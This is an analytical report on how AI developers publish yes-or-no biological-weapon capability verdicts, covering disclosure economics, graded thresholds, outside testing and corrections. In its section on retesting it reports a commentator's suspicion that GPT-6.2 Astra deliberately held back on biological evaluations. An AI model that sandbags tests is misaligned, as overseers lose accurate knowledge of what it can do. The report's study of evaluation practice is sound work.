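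A phrase can usefully replace a number when there is nothing to count, provided that the developer explains where the doubt comes from, but it is a poor substitute for scores when they exist. Also, no one can later show that a phrase like "some uncertainty" was wrong, since it is compatible with either outcome.

### Does a decision need a cut?

Developers can answer that they publish a yes or no because they have to make a yes-or-no decision. A company either releases a model or holds it back, and a filter on biology questions is either running or switched off. Everyone would interpret a probability differently.

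For many decisions, the margin doesn't matter. Anthropic notes that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a level if it already has the safeguards for that level in place. OpenAI would apply its High safeguards to Astra whether the model exceeded three thresholds by one point each or by thirty. An ordinary customer who wants to know which safeguards apply needs only the verdict.

Developers consider more than the yes-or-no verdict when they set safeguards, so readers who see only the verdict have less information than the people who issued it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, but still restricted access to its biology research abilities because they were so advanced. OpenAI classified both Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 as High, but let GPT-Rosalind-6 answer far more questions and made it available only to organisations OpenAI had approved.

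Other users of a verdict may also want a different probability cutoff. Suppose that wrongly treating a model as safe is L times as bad as wrongly treating it as dangerous. It then makes sense to treat the model as having crossed the threshold whenever the probability of a crossing is above 1/(1 + L). That cutoff is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 10% if missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A company that loses customers to unnecessary filters and a public health agency that would have to deal with an outbreak are unlikely to agree on L. Given a probability, each could apply its own cutoff. An agency given only "not crossed" can't tell whether the developer thought a crossing was 1% likely or 40% likely.

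The margin matters especially to people deciding which verdicts to examine. Anthropic evaluates its models against the same biological levels under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An official with time to examine one "no" in detail should presumably choose the one nearest the threshold, but could not tell from the verdicts alone whether Mythos 5 or a much weaker model was nearer.

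The margin also matters to anyone who needs time to prepare. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of its job is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Vaccines, screening systems and trained staff take years to put in place. Scores that approach a threshold from one model to the next give early warning, whereas yes-or-no verdicts give notice only once a model that crosses it exists.

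Developers can publish the margin on proxy tests without endangering anyone. OpenAI published Astra's eight scores, and they contain nothing that would help someone make a weapon. Ho and Berg found that developers often leave out details that are important to readers and unlikely to be hazardous. Secrecy is easier to justify for the expert exercises on which CB-2 mostly depends, because the evidence there consists of plans and ideas instead of percentages. Those exercises also have the fewest participants and the widest disagreement, so readers are least likely to see numbers for the most uncertain verdicts.

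## Verdicts with more than two values

Developers could publish more than a yes or no without publishing every score. They could add a value such as "near the threshold", or state how likely they think it is that the model has crossed the threshold. With each added value, officials learn more about how far the model is from the threshold, but so does anyone trying to work out the withheld evidence, and the developer has another label to choose from.

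A verdict with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits on average, and one with four carries at most 2 bits.

| Possible values | Most bits on average | Most it can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing a secret | A decision it could improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| crossed; not crossed | 1 | 2 | which safeguards a customer should expect |
| crossed; near; not crossed | 1.58 | 3 | which "no" an official should examine first |
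| chance of a crossing below 1%; 1–10%; 10–50%; above 50% | 2 | 4 | whether a health agency with its own cutoff should prepare |

The boundaries in the last row are the cutoffs for people who think a missed crossing is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, nine times as bad, or equally bad.

### What a third value is worth

Suppose that 80% of the models that get a "not crossed" verdict each have a 2% chance of having crossed the threshold, and the other 20% each have a 40% chance. A health agency loses 1 unit if it prepares for a model that has not crossed, and 9 units if it fails to prepare for one that has. It should therefore prepare whenever the chance that a model has crossed is above 10%.

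The agency can infer only the average chance, 9.6%, from a plain "not crossed", so it does nothing, at an expected loss of 0.86 units per model. If the developer labels the riskier 20% of these models "near", the agency prepares only for those, and its expected loss falls to 0.26. The extra label doesn't help an agency whose cutoff is below 2%, which prepares for every model, or one whose cutoff is above 40%, which prepares for none of the models judged "not crossed".

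Each extra verdict value helps less than the one before, so most of the benefit comes from the first one or two. If scores follow a bell curve, one well-placed cut, which gives a yes-or-no verdict, preserves about 64% of the variation in them. Two cuts preserve about 81%, and three preserve about 88%.

In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell proved that someone deciding alone never does worse with a finer signal, whatever the decision and the stakes, because they can always ignore the extra detail. A signal is finer than another if merging some of its values, or adding random noise to it, produces the other. A three-value verdict therefore can't hurt the agency as long as the line between "crossed" and "not crossed" stays where it was. If the developer moves some models from "crossed" to "near", the new verdict isn't finer than the old one, and Blackwell's result doesn't apply.

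A developer would have a reason to choose a middle value over a precautionary yes. If OpenAI had had an official middle value in July 2025, it could have put ChatGPT agent there and applied weaker safeguards instead of treating it as High. A "near" label needs obligations of its own so that it doesn't become an easy way to avoid a precautionary yes.

### Silence about the margin

Requiring developers to publish the margin might be unnecessary, because readers would assume the worst of any developer that withheld it. Economists call this argument unravelling, and Asseyer and Weksler credit it to several works published between 1978 and 1981, including papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

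Suppose a model with a "not crossed" verdict is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40 points below the threshold, and its developer wants readers to think it is far below. If no developer publishes its margin, readers assume an average of 20 points, so any developer with a larger margin gains by publishing. Readers then assume that the remaining margins average 10 points, so developers with margins above 10 publish, then those above 5, and so on until only models right at the threshold have unpublished margins. Readers therefore infer that any model with an unpublished margin is at the threshold.

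This works only if publishing has no downside for the developer, readers can check the claim, and everyone knows that the developer has measured the margin. In biology, publishing can have a downside because the evidence behind the margin may be hazardous. If developers consider that hazard as bad as a 5-point drop in readers' estimate, the unravelling stops early. Developers with margins below 10 points stay silent, and readers correctly assume that those margins average 5. If developers consider the hazard as bad as a 20-point drop, nobody publishes and readers again assume an average of 20.

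Readers can't interpret a developer's silence about its margin without knowing how hazardous the evidence is, and only the developer knows that. A developer with an embarrassingly small margin can say that its evidence is too dangerous to release, which is also what a developer with a comfortable margin and dangerous evidence would say. A coarse value such as "near" or "far below" reveals no biological content, so a developer would have a much weaker excuse for withholding it.

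Inconclusive tests weaken the argument further. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller who tests a product and sometimes gets no clear result. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, but buyers only partly treat silence as bad news because the test might have been inconclusive. Anthropic's exercises for CB-2 often have a handful of participants and ambiguous results, so silence about any one of them is weak evidence of bad news.

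Even a developer with good news may keep it quiet. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) shows that announcing good news can look bad if the audience has some information of its own, because the weakest of those with good news gain most from announcing it. Similarly, the developer of a modest model might not announce "not CB-2" because doing so could suggest that the verdict was close. The paper also finds that everyone discloses when standards are difficult enough to meet or finely graded enough. A grade such as "far below CB-2" would remove the ambiguity.

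All of this assumes that developers want their models to look far from the threshold. A company that sells AI models to biologists may also want those models to look capable, and OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 for that market.

### Why certifiers publish coarse grades

Economists have asked why organisations that measure quality in detail often publish only a pass or a seal. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that a certifier with no competitors makes the most money by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. Almost every seller gets the seal, and sellers pay for it because buyers would otherwise assume their quality is below the standard. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

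Nobody pays OpenAI or Anthropic for a verdict, so they lack a paid certifier's profit motive. But each developer alone has the best evidence about its own model, including access to the helpful-only version. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November and on several models in between. These verdicts resemble a seal that every applicant gets, although they may all be correct.

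Outside testers provide some competition. Readers learned more about GPT-6.2 Astra from the mixed changes SecureBio reported and the large improvements Sequitur Research reported than from OpenAI's "High" verdict. But these testers depend on the developer for early access, so they aren't rivals in Lizzeri's sense.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) argue in *Coarse Grades* that a certifier that wants only to inform the public may also prefer coarse grades if firms can decline to take part. A mediocre firm won't pay to have a mediocre score published, but it may pay for a "pass" that it shares with better firms.

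They work through a case in which quality is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale, here 0 to 100, and certification costs each firm the same amount. If that cost equals 40 points of reputation, exact grading attracts only firms that score 80 or more, and the public's typical error about a firm's quality is about 21 points. Pass-fail grading with a cutoff of 50 attracts half the firms and cuts the error to 14 points. The best scheme publishes exact scores from 80 up and a plain "pass" from 40 to 80, which cuts the error to 10 points. If certification costs 10 points instead, exact grading leaves an error of less than 3 points and pass-fail is much worse.

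Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that when the public starts with the same expectations about every firm, the best scheme is always either pass-fail or this mixture, which they call honors grading. The result depends on firms being free to refuse grading. Of the 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries for which they found grading data, only five gave exact grades or used more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades.

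For capability verdicts, coarse grades make sense mainly as a way to get a reluctant developer to publish anything at all. OpenAI and Anthropic already test their flagship models and publish verdicts, so they hardly need the incentive, and a law requiring verdicts would remove the need for it. Honors grading would also put the detail in the wrong place. If quality means distance below a dangerous threshold, honors grading would give exact margins for the safest models and only a "pass" to those closer to the threshold, where officials most need to know the difference.

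In banking, vagueness can protect the public directly. Goldstein and Leitner (2013), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, study what regulators should reveal after testing whether banks could survive a shock. Disclosure can do harm by destroying insurance, since nobody will insure a house once everyone knows it will burn down. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

In their model, a bank needs a certain level of capital to avoid a loss, and it can sell its risky assets for cash at the price the market expects them to be worth. If banks are sound on average, the regulator should disclose nothing, because every bank can then sell at a price that keeps it safe. If they are weak on average, disclosing nothing leaves all of them short of the capital they need, and the regulator does better by giving each bank one of two scores. For example, suppose there are three equally common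 kinds of bank, worth 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and a bank needs 1 to be safe. The average is 0.87, so no bank is safe if the regulator discloses nothing, and only the strongest kind is safe if it discloses everything. If it instead gives a high score to the first two kinds and a fifth of the weakest, the banks with that score are worth exactly 1 on average, so about 73% of all banks are safe.

If banks already know their own condition, the regulator generally needs more groups, because a very strong bank won't sell at a price that weak banks have lowered. If the regulator must also follow a fixed rule and never leave a stronger bank worse off than a weaker one, the best policy usually has two thresholds, which make three grades.

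The banking argument works because a high score makes a weak bank safer, but an AI model near a dangerous level does not become less capable when its developer groups it with weaker models under "not crossed". An agency that relies on the label prepares less. Theft is the one partial exception, because a thief who can't tell which model is nearest to CB-2 doesn't know which one to steal, though public benchmarks usually make that easy to guess.

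Leitner and Williams, in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, find that banks game a stress test when they know how the regulator runs it, but that secrecy can deter them from socially useful investments because they fear failing the test. Similarly, an AI developer that knew where an outside tester's "near" verdict began could train a model to stay just below it on the tested skills, while one that didn't know might remove useful biology knowledge from its model to be safe.

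### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind

Google has used an intermediate value since before either of its rivals adopted its current pair of levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines an "alert threshold" for each critical capability level, the point at which a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. An alert is therefore a forecast, and the right threshold for it depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. For example, the score on OpenAI's protein-function test rose by 0.10 between two releases, and the test's threshold is 0.60. A company that tested every release and expected gains of that size would set its alert threshold at about 0.50.

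Google has used the alert for two Gemini models, though in cybersecurity. According to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in early 2026 but not the critical level. ConductAtlas also reports that Google ran additional cyber tests on this model because its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had already reached the alert threshold. A yes-or-no verdict on the critical level would have been "not reached" for both, and readers would not have known that Google thought the line might be close. The alert still didn't show how much closer the newer model was, because a middle value covers a range and successive models can fall anywhere in it.

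Google's policy also says that if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, its response to an alert "may include updating the alert threshold". This is sensible if the first threshold was too low, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's experience with saturated tests suggests it often will be. But a company could raise the threshold after each alert and never strengthen its safeguards. Readers could see whether this was happening if the company published the old threshold, the new one and the model's result against both.

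In April 2026 Google added another value, the tracked capability level. In a later update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that it should help the company spot "less extreme risks sooner". The tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers the same low- to medium-resourced people as the critical level, except that the resulting attacks could do "significant but not severe harm". Unlike an alert, which warns about a higher threshold, a tracked level is itself a threshold, and when a model reaches it Google must assess the remaining risk and apply proportionate safeguards.

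A member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed the tracked levels in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but objected that the framework doesn't explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm. The two biological levels are otherwise almost the same. A company that wanted to avoid a critical verdict could describe the same evidence as pointing to the lesser harm, and outsiders would have no definition they could use to challenge it. The GovAI member also criticised the framework for not specifying when outside experts would take part or who could block a release.

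### Warning levels for separate obstacles

The critics who argued in June 2026 that levels describing a complete weapon favour a "no" verdict proposed that developers keep levels like CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each warning level would concern one obstacle to making a weapon, perhaps with separate levels for knowledge and practical execution. Developers would set measurable triggers in advance, such as how long a task takes in an uplift trial or how much human correction the model's work needs. If a model crossed one, its developer would have to strengthen its safeguards or justify not doing so. The proposal left specialists to set the actual levels.

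In the Mythos 5 exercise, 16 hours (two working days) replaced an estimated 40 to 95 working days of expert research planning, a time saving of at least twentyfold. The published verdict, "not CB-2", gave no indication of this saving. A warning level triggered by a fivefold saving would have made it part of the verdict and attached a consequence to it.

The same trigger would also have separated two models that both got a no. Graders estimated the work at 15 working days in the Mythos 5.2 exercise and 8.4 in the Opus 5.5 exercise, so the savings were about 7.5-fold and 4.2-fold if both sets of teams had 16 hours. But comparing across exercises would suggest that Mythos 5.2 was far weaker than Mythos 5, a difference that probably comes from the tasks and the graders. A developer could exploit this to lower the measured saving, either by choosing a task that skilled people already finish quickly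 or by recruiting graders who give low estimates of the time required. Fixing the task and the graders' instructions along with the trigger would protect against this.

False alarms are another problem. If a developer sets ten triggers and each has an independent 5% chance of going off by mistake, about 40% of models will set off at least one by mistake. The developer would then tighten safeguards unnecessarily, and would soon have a reasonable argument for raising the threshold on every trigger.

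Naming the obstacle also reveals more to someone with bad intentions. "The model has crossed the warning level for planning but not for execution" is more useful to them than "not CB-2" because it describes where the model helps. Five yes-or-no answers can carry up to five bits of information. A developer could instead publish only how many of the five levels the model crossed and give the details to officials privately. That number has six possible values, so it carries at most 2.58 bits.

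### Ratings of overall risk

Anthropic has moved towards a different kind of grading. Its Responsible Scaling Policy changed in February 2026, and according to hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview card, the new version places less emphasis on "rule-in/rule-out" thresholds and more on overall risk. System cards still include capability verdicts, but Anthropic now also publishes periodic Risk Reports that cover all its models, including those it uses only internally, and take its safeguards into account.

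In the first report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Someone who saw only the yes-or-no verdicts would probably have worried more about known weapons, because Claude Opus 4.6 already had the stronger safeguards for those, while Anthropic judged that the model could not yet help well-resourced actors produce novel ones. The ratings showed that Anthropic thought novel weapons were the greater risk and was less sure about them. One reason may be that its filters addressed known weapons, whereas its only listed measure against novel ones was to keep monitoring capabilities.

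The ratings were less informative about change. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, it considered the model significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, yet it again described the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". Better filters may have offset the added capability, but a reader can't tell because the rating combines capability and safeguards. A developer could therefore hide a rise in capability by overrating its safeguards. Publishing the capability verdict alongside the rating, as Anthropic does, limits this problem, but only if the verdict shows how far the model is from the threshold.

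Anthropic also distinguishes between marginal risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, which would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. A company's marginal risk can fall just because a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Google likewise considers other companies' public models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This comparison is reasonable for deciding whether one release makes the world more dangerous, but if every company used it, each could call its own contribution small while the total grew. Anthropic's promise to address both risks partly solves this problem, provided that readers can tell which risk a verdict of "low" describes.

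The words are also vague, because Anthropic's summary attaches no probability to "very low" or "low". One reader might take "low" to mean a one-in-a-hundred chance over a year, and another a one-in-ten-thousand chance. A developer could move between those figures without changing the word. It could prevent this by defining each word as a range of probabilities over a stated period before it rates anything. Even without such a scale, a rating can be wrong, and Anthropic later had to correct one from February.

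## Checking a verdict from public evidence and by testing again

People can check a verdict only if some observation would count against it. It is fairly easy to think of one for "not crossed". A better-run test might put the same model above a threshold it had missed, a laboratory trial might find that the model helps people far more than its developer supposed, or investigators might trace an attack to the model's answers.

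A "crossed" verdict is harder to contradict than a "not crossed" one, because the developer responds to it by restricting what the model will do. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, the model may never have been dangerous, or nobody may have tried. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that a model classified as High has reached that level, and that with safeguards running, the chance of an attack traced to the model within a year is 1% if it has and 0.1% if it hasn't. An attack would raise the reader's probability to 91%. A year without one would lower it only to 49.8%, and it would take about 240 such years to bring it down to 10%.

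A precautionary yes is even harder to contradict, because the developer claims only that it could not rule the level out. Even a later trial that found no uplift would not make that claim false, since the developer was unsure at the time. So most known errors will be wrong noes, even if developers give wrong yeses just as often.

Some wrong "no" verdicts will also stay hidden. Few groups have the money and the intention to use a model at the CB-2 level, so years could pass without an attack even if a model could replace a world-leading specialist. Developers also hold most of the evidence of misuse. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that, since the previous summer, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons and make poisons. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees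 thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

OpenAI said most of the questions concerned poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). The answers clearly show that the safeguards missed things. They are weaker evidence that the models enabled novices, because a readable guide does not show that a novice could succeed with it, and Gizmodo introduced Pearl's article with the judgement that reliable books are probably still more dangerous.

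The Decoder also relays that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, but doesn't specify which rating. It could equally have been an internal score or the High classification. If it was the High classification, OpenAI privately withdrew a precautionary yes while publicly continuing to classify new flagship models as High. Readers of the system cards had no way to learn of the change.

### Reading the published evidence

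The easiest check is to read a system card and judge whether its evidence supports its verdict. In September 2026, outside researchers did this for Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Using only public evidence, they agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed it, but they criticized how little evidence the verdict rested on.

Most of the evidence came from exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. No expert rated the model equal to a world-leading specialist. But if 40% of suitable chemists would have rated it that highly, a panel of three would still include none of them about 22% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a panel of ten.

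The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had not brought out the model's full ability on one automated test, a biological design task. The people who set the human baseline could spend up to two or three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). At list prices those tokens cost $50, while the reviewers put an equivalent scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

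Money is a crude way to compare a model's token allowance with a person's time, since a model can write far more in a million tokens than a person can in three hours. The reviewers asked for better evidence of how the score changes as the allowance grows. If the score levels off, there is no longer reason to suspect that the allowance was too small. If it is still rising at one million tokens, the published figure is too low. The suspicion is plausible because Anthropic earlier found that three of its models improved on nearly every measure when they had more time and more attempts.

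The reviewers' strongest criticism was that no outside group appeared to have tested the model's chemical and biological abilities. Anthropic had given third parties a near-final version to test for other risks, such as a model acting on its own. It had disclosed nothing similar for weapons, where its verdict depended most on subjective ratings and where it admitted some uncertainty. The reviewers also noted that Anthropic seemed to have added no new automated test for CB-2 since May, and warned that this depth of evaluation would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

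This kind of review is good at catching conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, which is how Ho and Berg found a threshold of 125%. But the review can't detect missing evidence. If Anthropic had left an exercise in which Mythos 5.1 did alarmingly well out of the card, the reviewers would still have agreed with the verdict.

A careful reader can also remain undecided. After reading OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, thezvi doubted that the models deserved to be called Critical in biology, but was "not so confident that they don't".

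### Running the tests again

Anyone with an account can question a released model, so outsiders can in principle repeat a developer's tests, but the safeguards that follow a yes verdict block many of the relevant questions. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts. An outsider who asks such a model dangerous questions learns about its safeguards but very little about its knowledge, so better safeguards make a developer's verdict harder to check.

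GPT-Rosalind-6, the version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses less, is available to life-science organisations that can demonstrate a legitimate mission and a credible use. According to Infobae, OpenAI also has a separate route for government bodies working on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. An agency on that route could presumably run its own tests with far fewer refusals, although OpenAI decides who gets access.

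The model may also have changed since the verdict. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI cautions that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions and can differ from the scores it published at launch. Someone who tests a model again months later might therefore get a different score from the one behind the verdict without either score being wrong.

Scoring conventions can also change the result. For the tacit-knowledge test, Infobae reports that OpenAI took the model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time, its attempts are independent, and every wrong attempt gives the same answer. The most frequent of 32 answers would then be right nearly 90% of the time. An outsider who asked each question once would get a noticeably lower score from the same model. OpenAI and SecureBio also score refusals differently.

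Developers keep many of their test questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Outsiders can write new questions about the same skill, but a difference in scores may then come from the questions. Even if two sets of 150 independent questions are equally hard, a gap of up to about 11 points between the scores could be chance. A retest of this size can confirm that a model is far above a threshold, as Astra was on the virology test, but it can't reliably show which side of the threshold a model is on when its score is close.

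Repeating a test also doesn't remove an error that affects both tests. thezvi, who suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back in OpenAI's biological tests, saw possible signs of the same thing in its answers to SecureBio and in some work for the UK AI Security Institute. If he is right, the outside scores would agree with the developer's because the model underperformed on both.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

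Access before release avoids refusals, because the developer can supply a version without safeguards. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after first getting access. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had only eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026.

SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, all built on the same trained model. One had OpenAI's automated biological filters disabled, leaving only the model's trained refusals. Another, which OpenAI never released, had neither the filters nor the refusals. The rest had the full safeguards that customers would encounter. On 6 November, during the assessment, OpenAI supplied updated versions of the configurations it planned to launch.

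The variants scored between about 59% and 62% on the virology test, level with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of SecureBio's chart. Outside testers do this kind of comparison better than developers because they can test rival companies' models in the same way. On a test of reproducing published biological AI tools from the papers alone, the variant without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, beating the published results in some cases. On a test of getting past a biosecurity check, it scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

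SecureBio's scores also provide a rough check on OpenAI's. On its virology test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with refusals counted as right. SecureBio's score for the same model was about 58%, which falls between the two, as a score that leaves out refusals should.

SecureBio's most important finding was that the variant without automated filters refused only 2.1% of requests to get past the biosecurity check. Earlier OpenAI models in the same condition had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI fixed the fault before release, supplying an updated variant that refused every request. Customers would have had the filters, and every variant with full safeguards refused throughout. But attackers can sometimes get around filters, and OpenAI may switch them off for approved users, so the model's own refusals matter.

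In its published summary, SecureBio neither endorsed nor disputed a capability level. Its results fit OpenAI's High verdict, because the virology score is about twice the 31% that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. They provide much less evidence about the Critical level.

Sequitur Research, the other outside group, came closer to testing for Critical by measuring how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out with nobody steering it once a run had started. The workflow used only harmless organisms and would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model designed the experiment, operated the simulated instruments and recovered from mistakes. In the passage of the card that Turner reproduces, OpenAI concedes that this test does not yet have an indicative threshold for concern, so no score would automatically count as evidence for a yes.

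OpenAI announced its verdict on 17 November, but SecureBio did not publish its summary and full technical report until 2 December. In those two weeks, the public had to rely mainly on OpenAI's card to learn what the outside testers had found.

### The laboratory trial of 2026

None of these tests involves novices doing laboratory work, but the trial run by Active Site did. The trial, whose results came out in February 2026, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

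The published estimate of uplift, pooled from the individual tasks, was nevertheless that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two results point in different directions because so few people finished the whole sequence. One more success among those with models and one fewer among the others would have reversed the whole-sequence comparison.

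This affects the verdicts of summer 2025, when OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5 as High without "definitive evidence". The trial's implications for those verdicts depend on how much help counts as "meaningful", which the definition of High does not specify. The table gives the approximate probability that the models' help exceeded various amounts, assuming that the uncertainty about uplift follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

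| If "meaningful" help means that success on a typical task is | Probability that the models gave it |
|---|---|
| any more likely than without the model | 85% |
| at least 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| at least twice as likely | 13% |
| at least three times as likely | 1% |

Readers can cite the trial for or against the High verdict, depending on whether they count any improvement as meaningful or only a doubling. Either way, the trial doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to take precautions, because OpenAI said it couldn't rule out High, and the trial's interval for the improvement includes more than a doubling. But anyone who took the 2025 verdicts to mean that ChatGPT plainly enabled novices has to explain why only four of the 77 participants finished.

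The trial was also too small to settle the matter by comparing how many people completed the whole sequence. In the control group, 6.6% did. The models would have had to raise that to about 22% for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a doubling with the same reliability would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times the size of this trial.

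The trial may not have covered the models that received the verdicts, since it used those available in mid-2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 only in August. Its comparison group also differs from the one in the definition of High, which counts help beyond the tools of 2021, because the novices without models had a newer internet. By February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had moved on to more capable models, which the trial did not test. A laboratory trial can check a verdict, but by the time it finishes, a better model has usually replaced the one in question.

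### Corrections

Developers sometimes find their own mistakes. OpenAI corrected SecureBio's specialised-biology score for GPT-6 Astra by 2.4 points eight weeks after the model's card appeared. Infobae reports that the error came from web search, but not who noticed it. Only OpenAI and SecureBio were in a position to know how the test had run.

An outsider would have struggled to find this error, because detecting a 2.4-point difference with a fresh set of questions would take more than 3,000 of them. Someone might have spotted it from a full description of the set-up that mentioned web search. The correction did not affect a verdict, but SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on this test, and the uncorrected score would have made the decline look 2.4 points larger.

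Mistakes in setting up tests seem fairly common. On 22 September, OpenAI recorded in the same card's change log that it had revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration. A dated log lets outsiders see that a figure changed, and when.

Anthropic's correction was more serious. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it revised its February rating of the risk from its models from "very low" to "low". This presumably concerns known chemical and biological weapons, since Anthropic had already rated the risk from novel ones "low" in February. (In the same report it also raised its current rating for misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", which is a separate change with a separate cause.)

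The February rating relied on safeguards that were not running everywhere. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and talked with its models. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so Anthropic's reviewers received no record of the conversations the filters would have flagged. Anthropic conceded that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

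To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search the conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to elicit harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, though the model may have missed some harmful conversations.

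Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, and The Next Web mentions no outsider who had discovered it. An outside tip did lead Anthropic to another breach on the same platforms, in which a few contractors used models beyond their assigned work. In principle, any of the 50,000 could have noticed that the model answered questions it should have blocked, but they had little reason to connect this with a published risk rating. A reader of the February report could not have found the gap, because the assessment did not cover the platforms.

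The correction did not change Anthropic's capability verdicts. Anthropic treated its models as having CB-1 capabilities both before and after the correction, and the mistake was about how well it had contained them. Anthropic concluded more broadly from the discovery that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

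## Checking evidence that stays secret

Developers can't safely publish all the evidence behind a biological verdict, but there are ways to check it without making it public. Reviewers can read the evidence under a confidentiality agreement. The developer can seal it, so that later changes would show. A law can require the developer to keep it or give it to an official. Both sides can also agree on a device that runs the test and shows only the result.

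| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Whom outsiders must trust | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with access | secret evidence and answers to questions | a published opinion | the reviewers, and the developer's choice of what to show them | the developer leaves something out |
| Sealed record | tests, decision rule and scores | a short code, and later the file itself | whoever opens the file | the tests were poor to begin with |
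| Legal duty | a summary or a full report, depending on the law | a file in an office, and the threat of a penalty | the regulator | nobody examines the verdict |
| Yes-or-no instrument | the object or model, and the test | a yes or a no | whoever built the instrument | it measures the wrong thing |

### Reviewers with access

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, has seen unpublished evidence behind several of Anthropic's risk assessments. The first was a pilot report on the risk of harmful actions by Claude Opus 4 itself. Anthropic (2025) redacted passages that could help someone misuse a model, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. According to METR (2025), Anthropic also shared internal documents, answered questions in writing and made key employees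 available for interviews. METR (2026) also had the unredacted text when it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its published review covers the redactions.

METR's next review found an error that no reader could have found from the public text. The review covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that claimed a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had saturated, so the claim relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic gave METR a nonpublic supplement with the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of its own research.

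The main survey question asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that a respondent who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 respondents initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

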